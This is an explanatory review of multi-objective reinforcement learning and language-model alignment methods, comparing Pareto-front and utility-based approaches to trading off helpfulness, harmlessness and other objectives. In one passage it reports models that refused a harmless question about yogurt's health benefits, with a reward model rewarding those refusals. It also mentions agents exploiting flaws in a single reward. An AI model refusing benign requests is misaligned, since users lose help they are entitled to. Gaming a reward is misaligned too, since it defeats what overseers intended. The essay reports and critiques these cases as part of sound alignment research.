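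### Choosing which weights to train on

Lee and colleagues argue that drawing weights from a fixed distribution leaves the model poorly trained for some users. Their method, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and trains one model on the weighted sum. During training, it shifts the distribution towards weights for which the current model scores lowest.

The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful prompts. All methods used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups whose expert models are trained on mixtures of the rewards. The last two columns give each method's average and lowest weighted scores across eleven preference vectors.

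| Method | Processor hours | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's lead here is much larger than the variation between runs, although Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea. On a summarisation task, MAESTRO's hypervolume was only negligibly higher than that of Bone Soups (1.478 to 1.470), and MAESTRO came third on average weighted score. The two reward models for that task hardly conflict, so there is little to trade off.

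A weakness of MAESTRO's rule for choosing weights is that a low score doesn't mean the model could do better. In the mining example, even a perfect agent earns only 5 at equal weights, compared with 10 when all the weight is on one mineral. MAESTRO would therefore concentrate on equal weights, even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. Choosing the weights with the largest utility loss would avoid this, but it requires knowing the best achievable score for every set of weights.

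High scores can also reflect faults in the reward models. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals.

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues say they aim for a policy that can provide any point of the Pareto front. According to the appendix, their theoretical guarantee covers "only the supported subset of the front", meaning the policies that are best for some choice of weights. They add that this subset is the same as the whole front when policies can be mixed freely and the weights are positive, but call this an idealisation for any single model.

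### One adapter for each objective

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the preference into the model's parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original parameters $W_0$ of each layer fixed and trains a small adapter $\Delta_m$ for each objective. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, the layer becomes

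$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + c \sum_m w_m\, \Delta_m,$$

where $c$ is a constant. This looks like a rewarded soup, but LambdaMix trains the adapters together. In each step, the mixed model writes several responses to a prompt, and the same weights that mixed the adapters also determine how much each objective counts in the update.

On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in LambdaMix moved average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points and average harmlessness by up to 1.98. When the weights were given in the prompt instead, the ranges were only 0.30 and 0.38. Hypervolume was 0.87 for LambdaMix and 0.78 for the prompt version. Varying the weights only when mixing the adapters, or only when scoring responses, produced ranges of less than 0.2. On another model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained experts achieved a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

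These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that putting the weights in the prompt worked best. But the papers used different models and training algorithms, and Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO, so it is unclear which design is better. Both papers show that training matters. Lee and colleagues found that prompting an untrained model with weights covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range that MAESTRO did. *MATO* (2026) similarly reports that methods without training gave good responses but spread them badly across the trade-offs.

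In LambdaMix, the same weights can imply different trade-offs on different prompts, because the method divides each score's deviation from the average by the spread of that score among the responses to the same prompt. Suppose the weights are equal and the spread is 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. One point of harmlessness counts as much as four points of helpfulness. On a prompt where the spreads are reversed, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four of harmlessness. The model might therefore give up three points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness on the first prompt, and three points of harmlessness for one of helpfulness on the second. Together, these trades would lower the total for each objective by two points.

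Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that the training need not maximise a fixed weighted sum of the raw scores. Dividing the scores by their spread increased hypervolume for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two reward models use different scales. It reduced hypervolume for two of four models on maths problems with formatting instructions, and for both models on a rewriting task. The division is therefore useful for putting scores on a common scale, but multiplying each objective's scores by a fixed factor could do that without changing the trade-off from prompt to prompt.

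### Learning the rewards from comparisons

The language-model methods above start with a reward model for each objective. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) instead learn the whole reward vector from comparisons. A teacher judges which of two short stretches of behaviour is better under a given weight vector. The reward model $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ has one output for each objective, and predicts the teacher's answer from the difference between the two stretches' values of $\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t, a_t)$. Comparisons under many different weights let it separate the objectives. An existing algorithm, Envelope Q-learning, then trains a policy on the learned rewards.

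Mu and colleagues tested this on control tasks, such as charging a battery and driving on a motorway, using a program as the teacher, which calculated its answers from the true rewards. A person would probably find the questions hard, because answering them means judging which behaviour would be better if, say, safety counted for 37 per cent. Decision analysts have found that people struggle with hypothetical trade-offs of this kind.

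On the battery and motorway tasks, the method achieved a higher expected utility than an agent trained on the true rewards. Mu and colleagues attribute this to preferences giving more flexible guidance. But their teacher had no information beyond the true rewards, so the learned rewards were probably just easier to train on.

The paper claims to prove that preferences can yield policies across the entire Pareto frontier. One theorem covers convex fronts, where trying all weights is enough. Another covers fronts of any shape and would keep Z in the mining example, but its method amounts to listing all policies and checking them for dominance by comparing every pair on each objective separately. The algorithm in the experiments trains on weighted sums, so it would miss Z.

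*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats each teacher's preferences as an objective. For example, one teacher wants a simulated cheetah to run fast and another wants it to save energy. The method learns a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies that weight the teachers differently. Adikari and colleagues say they adopt the utility-based approach and define the solution as the convex coverage set, which makes their paper the clearest of these about what its method should find.

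Like Mu and colleagues, LEMUR's developers tested their method only on control and robot tasks, mostly with programs as teachers. LEMUR had a much higher hypervolume than Mu and colleagues' method on a hopping robot (3.67 million versus 2.27 million). On the other three tasks, the differences were within the variation between runs, and Mu and colleagues' method had a higher average on two of them. In a small test with people, LEMUR's developers acted as the teachers, and each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour.

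Adikari and colleagues also report that an agent trained on everyone's pooled comparisons made no progress, while LEMUR did nearly as well as an agent given the true rewards. However, they took each teacher's score from the policy in the set that suited that teacher best. This favours a set of six policies over a single one, and two policies that each ignored one of the teachers could score just as well as a good range of compromises.

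In a further experiment, they replaced the weighted sum with a utility function that gives more weight to the worse-off teacher, or two thirds of the weight when there are two teachers. The formula applies this function to the rewards at each step, which is fair at each step but not necessarily overall. An agent trained this way can make the same mistake as the mining agent that is rewarded with each day's utility and digs at Z on both days.

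### Which approach is this?

| Method | What it claims to deliver | Utility in training | Main measures | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Any point of the Pareto front | Weighted sums | Hypervolume and weighted scores | Language models |
| LambdaMix | A range of trade-offs from one model | Weighted sums, rescaled for each prompt | Hypervolume and range of average scores | Language models |
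| Mu and colleagues' method | The entire Pareto frontier | Weighted sums | Expected utility and hypervolume | Control tasks |
| LEMUR | The convex coverage set | Weighted sums, apart from one experiment | Each teacher's best return and hypervolume | Control tasks |

In effect, these methods follow the utility-based approach for linear utility. Each looks for policies that maximise a weighted sum, and none looks for undominated policies that aren't best for any weights. Other recent work on language models uses the same vocabulary. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains a model to give more distinct responses to different preference vectors, and says that this preserves the diversity of the Pareto frontier.

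But these methods mostly skip the step that justifies the utility-based approach, which is finding out what users want before choosing a class of utility functions. Researchers assume weighted sums, much as the axiomatic approach assumes the Pareto front. This applies to published methods, and companies may train their products differently.

With linear utility, it also makes no difference whether a method evaluates averages or single responses. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) defines a user's reward as the weighted sum of one response's scores, while *Beyond Compromise* (2026) states the goal as a vector of expected returns. Both lead to the same policy because SER and ESR agree for weighted sums.

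### What do users with non-linear preferences lose?

Suppose a language model can respond to a risky question in three ways, with these made-up scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

- a full answer: (10, 0)
- a refusal: (0, 10)
- a partial answer with the dangerous details left out: (4, 4)

A user wants each response to be reasonably good on both, so their utility is the smaller of the two scores. The partial answer is best for this user, but it does not maximise any weighted sum of the scores. With equal weights, the sum is 5 for the full answer and for the refusal, and 4 for the partial answer. If the original model gives all three with equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the full answer 42 per cent of the time, the refusal 42 per cent, and the partial answer 16 per cent. The user's average utility is then 0.6, but it would be 4 if the model always gave the partial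 answer. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model almost never gives the partial answer.

With $\beta = 1$, the trained model averages about (4.8, 4.8), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, so it largely satisfies a user who cares only about average scores. Even a model that never randomises can produce such averages by answering half of a large set of similar prompts and refusing the rest. If only averages matter, convex coverage sets are therefore a better choice for language models than for the mining agent, which has to commit to one site.

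But people usually read one response at a time, and someone whose harmless question was refused isn't helped by a full answer to somebody else. The usual metrics don't capture this loss because they average scores over many prompts. Karouzos and Aletras, for example, asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing. With equal weights, the response scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it scored 8.0 and 7.8, so the user who asked for a balance got a worse response on both counts. The difference may be due to chance, since these are single responses, but it doesn't show in the averages, where the same model followed its weights well.

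The loss isn't inevitable, because the partial answer would be the best response at equal weights if it scored (7, 7). Many real compromises may be like this, since a short warning can make an answer safer without making it much less useful. When Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO which animals one can hunt for fun, the response at equal weights listed the animals and added advice about local laws and licences.

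Some methods go beyond weighted sums. *Projection Optimization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work uses weighted sums, which rules out policies that favour the worst-off objective. It instead maximises a non-linear function by solving a series of problems with linear weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective subject to minimum levels for the others, and tests this on language models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines weights for some objectives with constraints on the rest. Minimum levels suit a user who wants the model to be safe enough and then as helpful as possible. But if the minimums apply to averages, a model can meet them and still give a few very harmful responses.

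Another difficulty is that the predictions of reward models trained on comparisons depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 4 to every harmlessness score for a prompt therefore changes neither the predictions nor how a weighted sum ranks the responses, but it can change which response has the higher minimum score. For example, if one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and another scores 4 and 2, the first has the higher minimum, 3 against 2. After the addition, the scores are (3, 9) and (4, 6), and the second has the higher minimum, 4 against 3. Before training a model for a user who judges responses by their minimum score, someone therefore has to decide which levels of helpfulness and harmlessness are equally good, and the comparisons alone can't determine that.

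## Which trade-offs should an aligned agent offer?

An aligned agent should act as the people it serves would want. When the things they want conflict, someone has to choose a trade-off, and whoever lists the options has already made part of that choice by leaving some out. A Pareto front includes every option that can't be improved on one measured objective without getting worse on another, while a utility-based set includes only the options some plausible user would pick.

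### Why not leave the trade-off to engineers?

In 2018, Peter Vamplew and others argued that aligning an agent with human values is a multi-objective problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues restate the argument in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An agent's behaviour depends on its reward, so an error or omission in a single reward can produce unwanted behaviour. Giving each aspect of the task its own objective may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

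Hayes and colleagues add the moral objection mentioned earlier, that writing a single reward puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". They also argue that separate objectives make an agent's mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. With a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total reward by 3.451. If it had separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then object that the robot overestimated the risk, or that a small risk of a harmless bump was worth taking.

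These are good reasons for keeping the objectives separate, but they don't determine which policies to offer, or to whom. In the reservoir example, offering a list of policies moves the choice from the engineer to the government, which is the decision maker, but the people in the town who would be flooded may still have no say.

### Offering every efficient option

The Pareto approach is to train policies across the whole Pareto front and let people choose among them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes alignment research as moving from a single reward to a vector of rewards and a search for the Pareto set. The appeal is that developers leave out only dominated policies, so they don't have to judge anyone's values.

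With many objectives, though, Pareto dominance rules out few policies. If 256 policies had independent random values on each objective, about 6 would be undominated with two objectives and about 226 with ten. An agent built on Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten, according to *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, while most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few, usually two to four. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that considers about seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single tank. Real objectives often rise and fall together, which leaves fewer undominated policies, but a person may still face dozens of options.

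For each objective, the front also contains a policy with the highest achievable value, however poorly that policy does on the others. A front for self-driving cars therefore includes the fastest car, however dangerous it is. Developers can set a minimum level of safety and remove every policy below it. They can do this before or after computing the front and get the same result, because any policy that dominates one meeting the minimum is at least as safe and so meets it too.

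Unlike a Pareto front, a convex coverage set can leave out every solution that meets a minimum added later. Suppose the mining agent must commit to one site and the owner insists on at least 3 tonnes of each mineral. Filtering the Pareto front of X, Y and Z leaves Z, but filtering the convex coverage set of X and Y leaves nothing. Developers who train on weighted sums and plan to add safety limits later may therefore have nothing left to offer. With either set, somebody has to choose the minimum, and the remaining options then reflect that person's values.

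Even without a minimum, the front is neutral only between the objectives that someone chose to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who cares about more attributes of the world than anyone could list for a robot. Suppose digging at Z pollutes a river and digging at W doesn't. Z dominates W on the two minerals, so a front based only on minerals leaves W out, and an owner who cares about the river is never offered W. Adding the river as a third objective brings W back. But apart from ties, adding an objective never removes a policy from the front and often adds some, so making the list fairer tends to make it longer.

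### Offering what a plausible user would choose

Under the utility-based approach, an agent offers a policy only if some plausible user would choose it, which can also exclude extremes. In the earlier example of three driving styles, anyone who values a point of safety at more than 5 units of speed prefers normal driving to fast driving. If researchers consider only such passengers plausible, the agent will never offer fast driving. The researchers have then limited risk by setting an exchange rate between safety and speed rather than a minimum level of safety.

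Whoever defines which utility functions are plausible therefore decides which trade-offs people never see. If researchers assume linear utility, an owner who wants Z is offered only X and Y. This mistake is harder to notice than an overlong list of 75 options, because an owner who sees two options has no reason to suspect a third.

One reply is to widen the class of utility functions. Adding the utility functions of alloy makers, who need equal amounts of both minerals, is enough to return Z to the solution set. But a researcher who keeps widening the class to be safe ends up including all increasing functions, and the solution set becomes the long list of policies on the Pareto front.

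Another reply is to learn the user's preferences during training. Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that learning every efficient trade-off takes a lot of computation and a few answers from the user can narrow the search. This also lets the researcher start from a wide class of utility functions without presenting the user with a long list of trade-offs. Whether it works depends on which questions people can answer and how the agent interprets their answers.

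### Getting from a set to one policy

Most research stops once it has produced a set of solutions. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that helping the user choose from the set is part of the problem, since a poor choice wastes the work that went into producing it.

Users are asked to compare options instead of stating weights or scores. People find it unnatural to say that they like a film "0.4 much", and the number may change with their mood or the weather. Saying which of two films they prefer is easier, and the answers are more consistent over time. The options should also be achievable. An owner who sees an imaginary site with 10 tonnes of both minerals may form unrealistic expectations, and the owner's answer doesn't help to choose between the real sites.

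Their method models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every value vector and how uncertain each estimate is. After each answer, it updates the model and picks another option to ask about, favouring options that are likely to beat the best one so far. It starts by assuming that utility is a weighted sum with equal weights. In simulations, this assumption helped early on, but keeping it throughout eventually gave worse results than starting without it, so the method drops it after a few questions. Linear utility is therefore a reasonable initial assumption about a new user if their answers can later correct it.

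Zintgraf and colleagues compared several kinds of question to ask users. In a pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the current favourite and one new option. In a ranking, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list of all the earlier ones. In simulations with five objectives, ranking generally led to better options than the other kinds of question, especially pairwise comparison.

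They then recruited 50 people online to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. Participants had one minute for each kind of question, enough to answer about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the others, and reached similar utility with all of them. More people put ranking first than any other method, although they felt that the system understood them best when it asked pairwise questions. Participants acted on behalf of a fictional person whose tastes the researchers had described, so the study is better evidence about how people like to answer than about whether they find what they want themselves.

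A trial with the city of Amsterdam used real preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated 256 settings for the traffic signals in one of the city's busiest areas, with 11 objectives covering delays and queues. Only 75 settings were undominated. Two of the city's traffic experts then searched these until they were satisfied:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings viewed, pairwise | 22 | 20 |
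| Settings viewed, ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time, ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

The trial weakens the objection that Pareto fronts are too long, because people can use a tool like this to search a front without reading all of it. But the two experts chose the same setting after ranking and different settings after pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice depended on the kind of question. That expert may have stopped searching too early, or experts' preferences may be less settled than a utility function implies. It is hard to tell with only two experts.

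An agent may be able to learn a user's preferences without asking questions. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* describes an agent by Harland and others that learns a Pareto set and watches how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of their preferences and switches to another policy in the set.

### Learning about the options and the user together

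The Amsterdam experts chose after the simulations had finished, but an ambulance service has to keep running while an agent learns where to station the ambulances, so the results during training matter too. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, study this situation in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with random results. The mining problem becomes a bandit if the sites' yields vary from day to day and are unknown at first.

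Thompson sampling is a standard method for bandits with a single reward. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. It therefore tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best.

Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS) extends this to several objectives by also keeping a distribution over the user's weights, and so assumes linear utility. Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), the method that Roijers and colleagues introduce, replaces the weights with a Gaussian process. In each round it takes these steps:

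1. Draw a plausible average result for every option from the data so far.
2. Remove any option whose drawn result is dominated.
3. Draw two plausible utility functions from the model of the user, and find the best remaining option under each.
4. If the two functions favour different options, and a statistical test confirms that these options differ, ask the user which result is better.
5. Take the option that the first function favours and record what happens.

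As the model of the user improves, the two functions disagree less often, so the questions become rarer.

One test closely resembles the mining example. Its five options have average results of (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and the user's utility is 6.25 times the product of the two numbers. The balanced option, (0.4, 0.4), is best with a utility of 1, and the next best have about 0.56. But, as with Z, no weighted sum ranks it first. Roijers and colleagues measured regret, the total utility lost by not always taking the user's best option. The regret of GUTS grew more and more slowly, while that of ITS didn't level off.

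On random problems with two objectives and 20 options, GUTS had only 5.8 per cent more regret after 1,500 rounds than Thompson sampling that knew the user's utility function from the start. When users needed a break of 20 rounds between questions, they got fewer than half as many questions, but GUTS's regret after 500 rounds was 39 per cent above that of the informed method. GUTS performed worse with four or six objectives. It still worked with small errors in users' answers but became unstable when the errors were about 20 per cent of the best option's utility.

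These tests simulated users with formulas, so they don't show how often real people would make mistakes or stop answering. Roijers and colleagues' claim that GUTS allows any utility function is also too strong. Their model assumes that similar results have similar utility, so it would poorly fit a user whose utility jumps at a safety threshold.

Many interactive methods assume much more than that. The 2024 method by Reymond and colleagues has a fixed budget of questions and simulates possible futures to decide when to ask them. They report that it finds the best option more often than methods that ask at fixed intervals. But it describes the user by a set of weights. Suppose the owner with regular customers prefers Z to X when asked, and then Z to Y. The first answer fits only weights on the first mineral below 0.4, and the second only weights above 0.6. No weights fit both, so the method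 has to treat one answer as a mistake or a change of mind. A better design would treat the contradiction as a sign that the user's utility isn't linear.

More recent work on bandits still assumes that preferences can be expressed as weights. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) models a user's rating as a weighted sum, with weights that may vary randomly from round to round. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) lets users describe their preferences in ordinary language and derives partial rankings from what they say. This makes answering easier, but a learning method can still learn only the preferences its model can represent.

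### What if the values on the list are wrong?

People choose between estimated outcomes, so an informed choice requires accurate estimates. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* (2017) introduces the preference radius, a measure of how accurate the estimates must be for the best choice to stay the same.

A list can be accurate enough for one user but mislead another, because the error a user can tolerate depends on their utility function. An owner who sells at market prices and puts a weight of 0.8 on the first mineral values X at 8 and Z at 4, so X remains the best choice as long as every estimate is off by less than 2 tonnes. For the owner with regular customers, Z is worth 4 and X about 3.2. If the estimates for X are 0.4 tonnes too high and those for Z 0.4 tonnes too low, X wrongly looks better.

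Long lists make this worse, since an option may look best only because its estimate is too high. Suppose all the options are equally good for the user, and the errors in their estimated utility are independent and normally distributed. The estimate for the best-looking option is then too high by about 0.8 standard deviations on average in a list of three, and by about 2.4 in a list of 75. Testing every policy again before the user chooses, as Hayes and colleagues recommend, reduces the errors but doesn't remove the bias, because the user then chooses by the new estimates. A further test of the chosen policy alone would give an unbiased estimate of what the user will get.

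### When the agent serves a group

An agent often affects many people who don't share a utility function. According to *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, such an agent's objectives must include everything that anyone affected considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect everyone's interests. A utility function written in advance for the whole group probably won't do this, because it may represent average preferences and neglect minorities. The group could instead vote on the policies in a Pareto set, but this takes time and has the usual problems of voting, such as the cycle in the committee of mine owners.

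The paper also describes combining individual utilities with a welfare function. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the utilities of $n$ people, and let $v_i^{\uparrow}$ be the $i$-th lowest of them. Two candidates are

$$\text{Generalised Gini: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow} \qquad\qquad \text{Nash: } \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right)^{1/n}$$

The Gini weights $w_i$ decrease, so the people who are worst off count most.

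Suppose two people own the mine, one caring only about the first mineral and the other only about the second. Their utilities are (10, 0) at X, (0, 10) at Y and (4, 4) at Z. The Nash function gives 0 for X and Y and 4 for Z. The Gini function also prefers Z if the worse-off owner has a weight above 0.6 and the weights add up to 1. Yet neither owner would choose Z alone. A set that contains each individual's favourite policy can therefore leave out the compromise they need as a group. (If they accept a coin toss between X and Y, each gets 5 tonnes on average, but one of them goes away with nothing.)

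There is a strong reason to prefer the Pareto front when an agent serves many people, even if each of them has linear utility. If the group's welfare rises with each person's utility, and each person's utility rises with the objectives, then the group's welfare rises with the objectives too. The front therefore contains a best policy for the group, provided that the group judges policies by their average outcomes.

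Choosing a welfare function still involves a value judgement. The Nash function has the advantage that its ranking doesn't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured, but it does depend on where zero is. If both owners already have 10 tonnes of their mineral and these count towards utility, X gives (20, 10) and Z gives (14, 14). X then scores slightly higher on the Nash function, with 14.1 against 14.

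### Extending the approach to a single objective

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues propose that agents with a single objective should also learn a set of policies for different utility functions. They give the example of a mining company that has promised customers a certain amount and could either mine as usual or take a gamble on exploration. If it breaks its contracts, it pays a penalty and damages its reputation, but nobody knows what the damage would cost. If $R$ is the amount mined, $d$ the price per unit, $p$ the penalty and $h$ the cost to the company's reputation, utility is

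$$u_h = d\,R - c(R)\,(p + h),$$

where $c(R)$ is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a policy for each of many values of $h$, and the managers choose between the policies.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the price is 1 and the penalty is 20. Mining as usual yields 100 and fulfils the contracts. Exploration yields 200 with probability 0.6, and otherwise yields 40 and breaks the contracts. Its expected utility is then $128 - 0.4h$, which exceeds 100 only if $h$ is below 70. The managers therefore only need to judge whether the company's reputation is worth more than 70.

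When the amount mined is the only objective, the Pareto front contains only the policies with the highest average. Exploration has the highest average, 136, so the front excludes the policy of mining as usual and the managers have no choice. The utility-based approach is clearly better here. A defender of the front could add broken contracts as a second objective, but only after recognising that contracts matter.

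Vamplew and colleagues treat risk in the same way. A common measure of a risky policy is its average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Developers usually fix $\alpha$ before training, but an agent could learn policies for many values of $\alpha$ and let people choose how cautious it should be. In the mining example, ignoring penalties, the usual policy is better by this measure if $\alpha$ is below 0.64. An agent could likewise learn policies for several discount factors, so that the user can see what they would give up by waiting for later rewards.

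Their proposal for safety departs furthest from the Pareto front. Some researchers worry that an agent that maximises its reward without limit will cause harmful side effects if the reward is slightly wrong. An agent that gathers resources, for example, might take more than it needs and leave too little for others. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility function that falls once the return $R$ passes a target $\omega$:

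$$u_{\omega} = -\,|\omega - R|$$

This function isn't increasing, so it violates the assumption that more is better, which both approaches normally use to discard policies. An agent that stops at 10 tonnes when it could take 20 is dominated on that single objective, so the Pareto front excludes it. The proposal can still produce a manageable set because it replaces the broad assumption with a narrow family of functions, one for each target.

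Vamplew and colleagues say that the end user makes the final decision. But developers choose the family, and the user sees only policies that suit some member of it. It is also doubtful that users should always set the target themselves, because if it exists to protect other people, someone other than the user should have a say in it. The paper does not test its proposals in experiments.

### Should ethical trade-offs stay open?

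Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue on ethical grounds for keeping a Pareto set. They object to rewards that combine moral considerations such as safety and fairness into one number, because this hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit flaws in that number. Moral objectives usually have no common scale, so the result also depends on arbitrary choices of units. They would give each virtue or moral value its own objective and report the trade-offs openly.

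Their criticism applies more to single rewards than to the utility-based approach, which also keeps the objectives separate during training. They also mention coverage sets with approval. But they have a reason to prefer the Pareto front. If people can't say how much fairness a unit of safety is worth, a researcher has little basis for calling some exchange rates plausible and others not.

They also admit that choosing a policy from the Pareto set "remains fundamentally underdetermined", which is the main weakness of this position. An agent has to act once it is deployed, so the trade-off can stay open only until then. Control room operators with a day to decide can study the Pareto front first, but there is no time to consult the passenger of a self-driving car that is about to crash.

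Ghasemi and Crowley suggest narrowing the choice by setting minimum levels for some virtues. They also sketch an architecture in which a hard filter first enforces the safety rules that nobody may trade away. A router then selects either a policy with a consistent character or one that aims at the best outcome, depending on the situation. The filter is the more convincing part, since it removes the worst extremes from the Pareto front without requiring anyone to weigh safety against other objectives. The router would learn to choose by optimising long-term social cooperation, so a learned objective would settle many of the trade-offs that the Pareto set was meant to leave to people. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether an agent built this way would still end up reducing ethics to a single reward.
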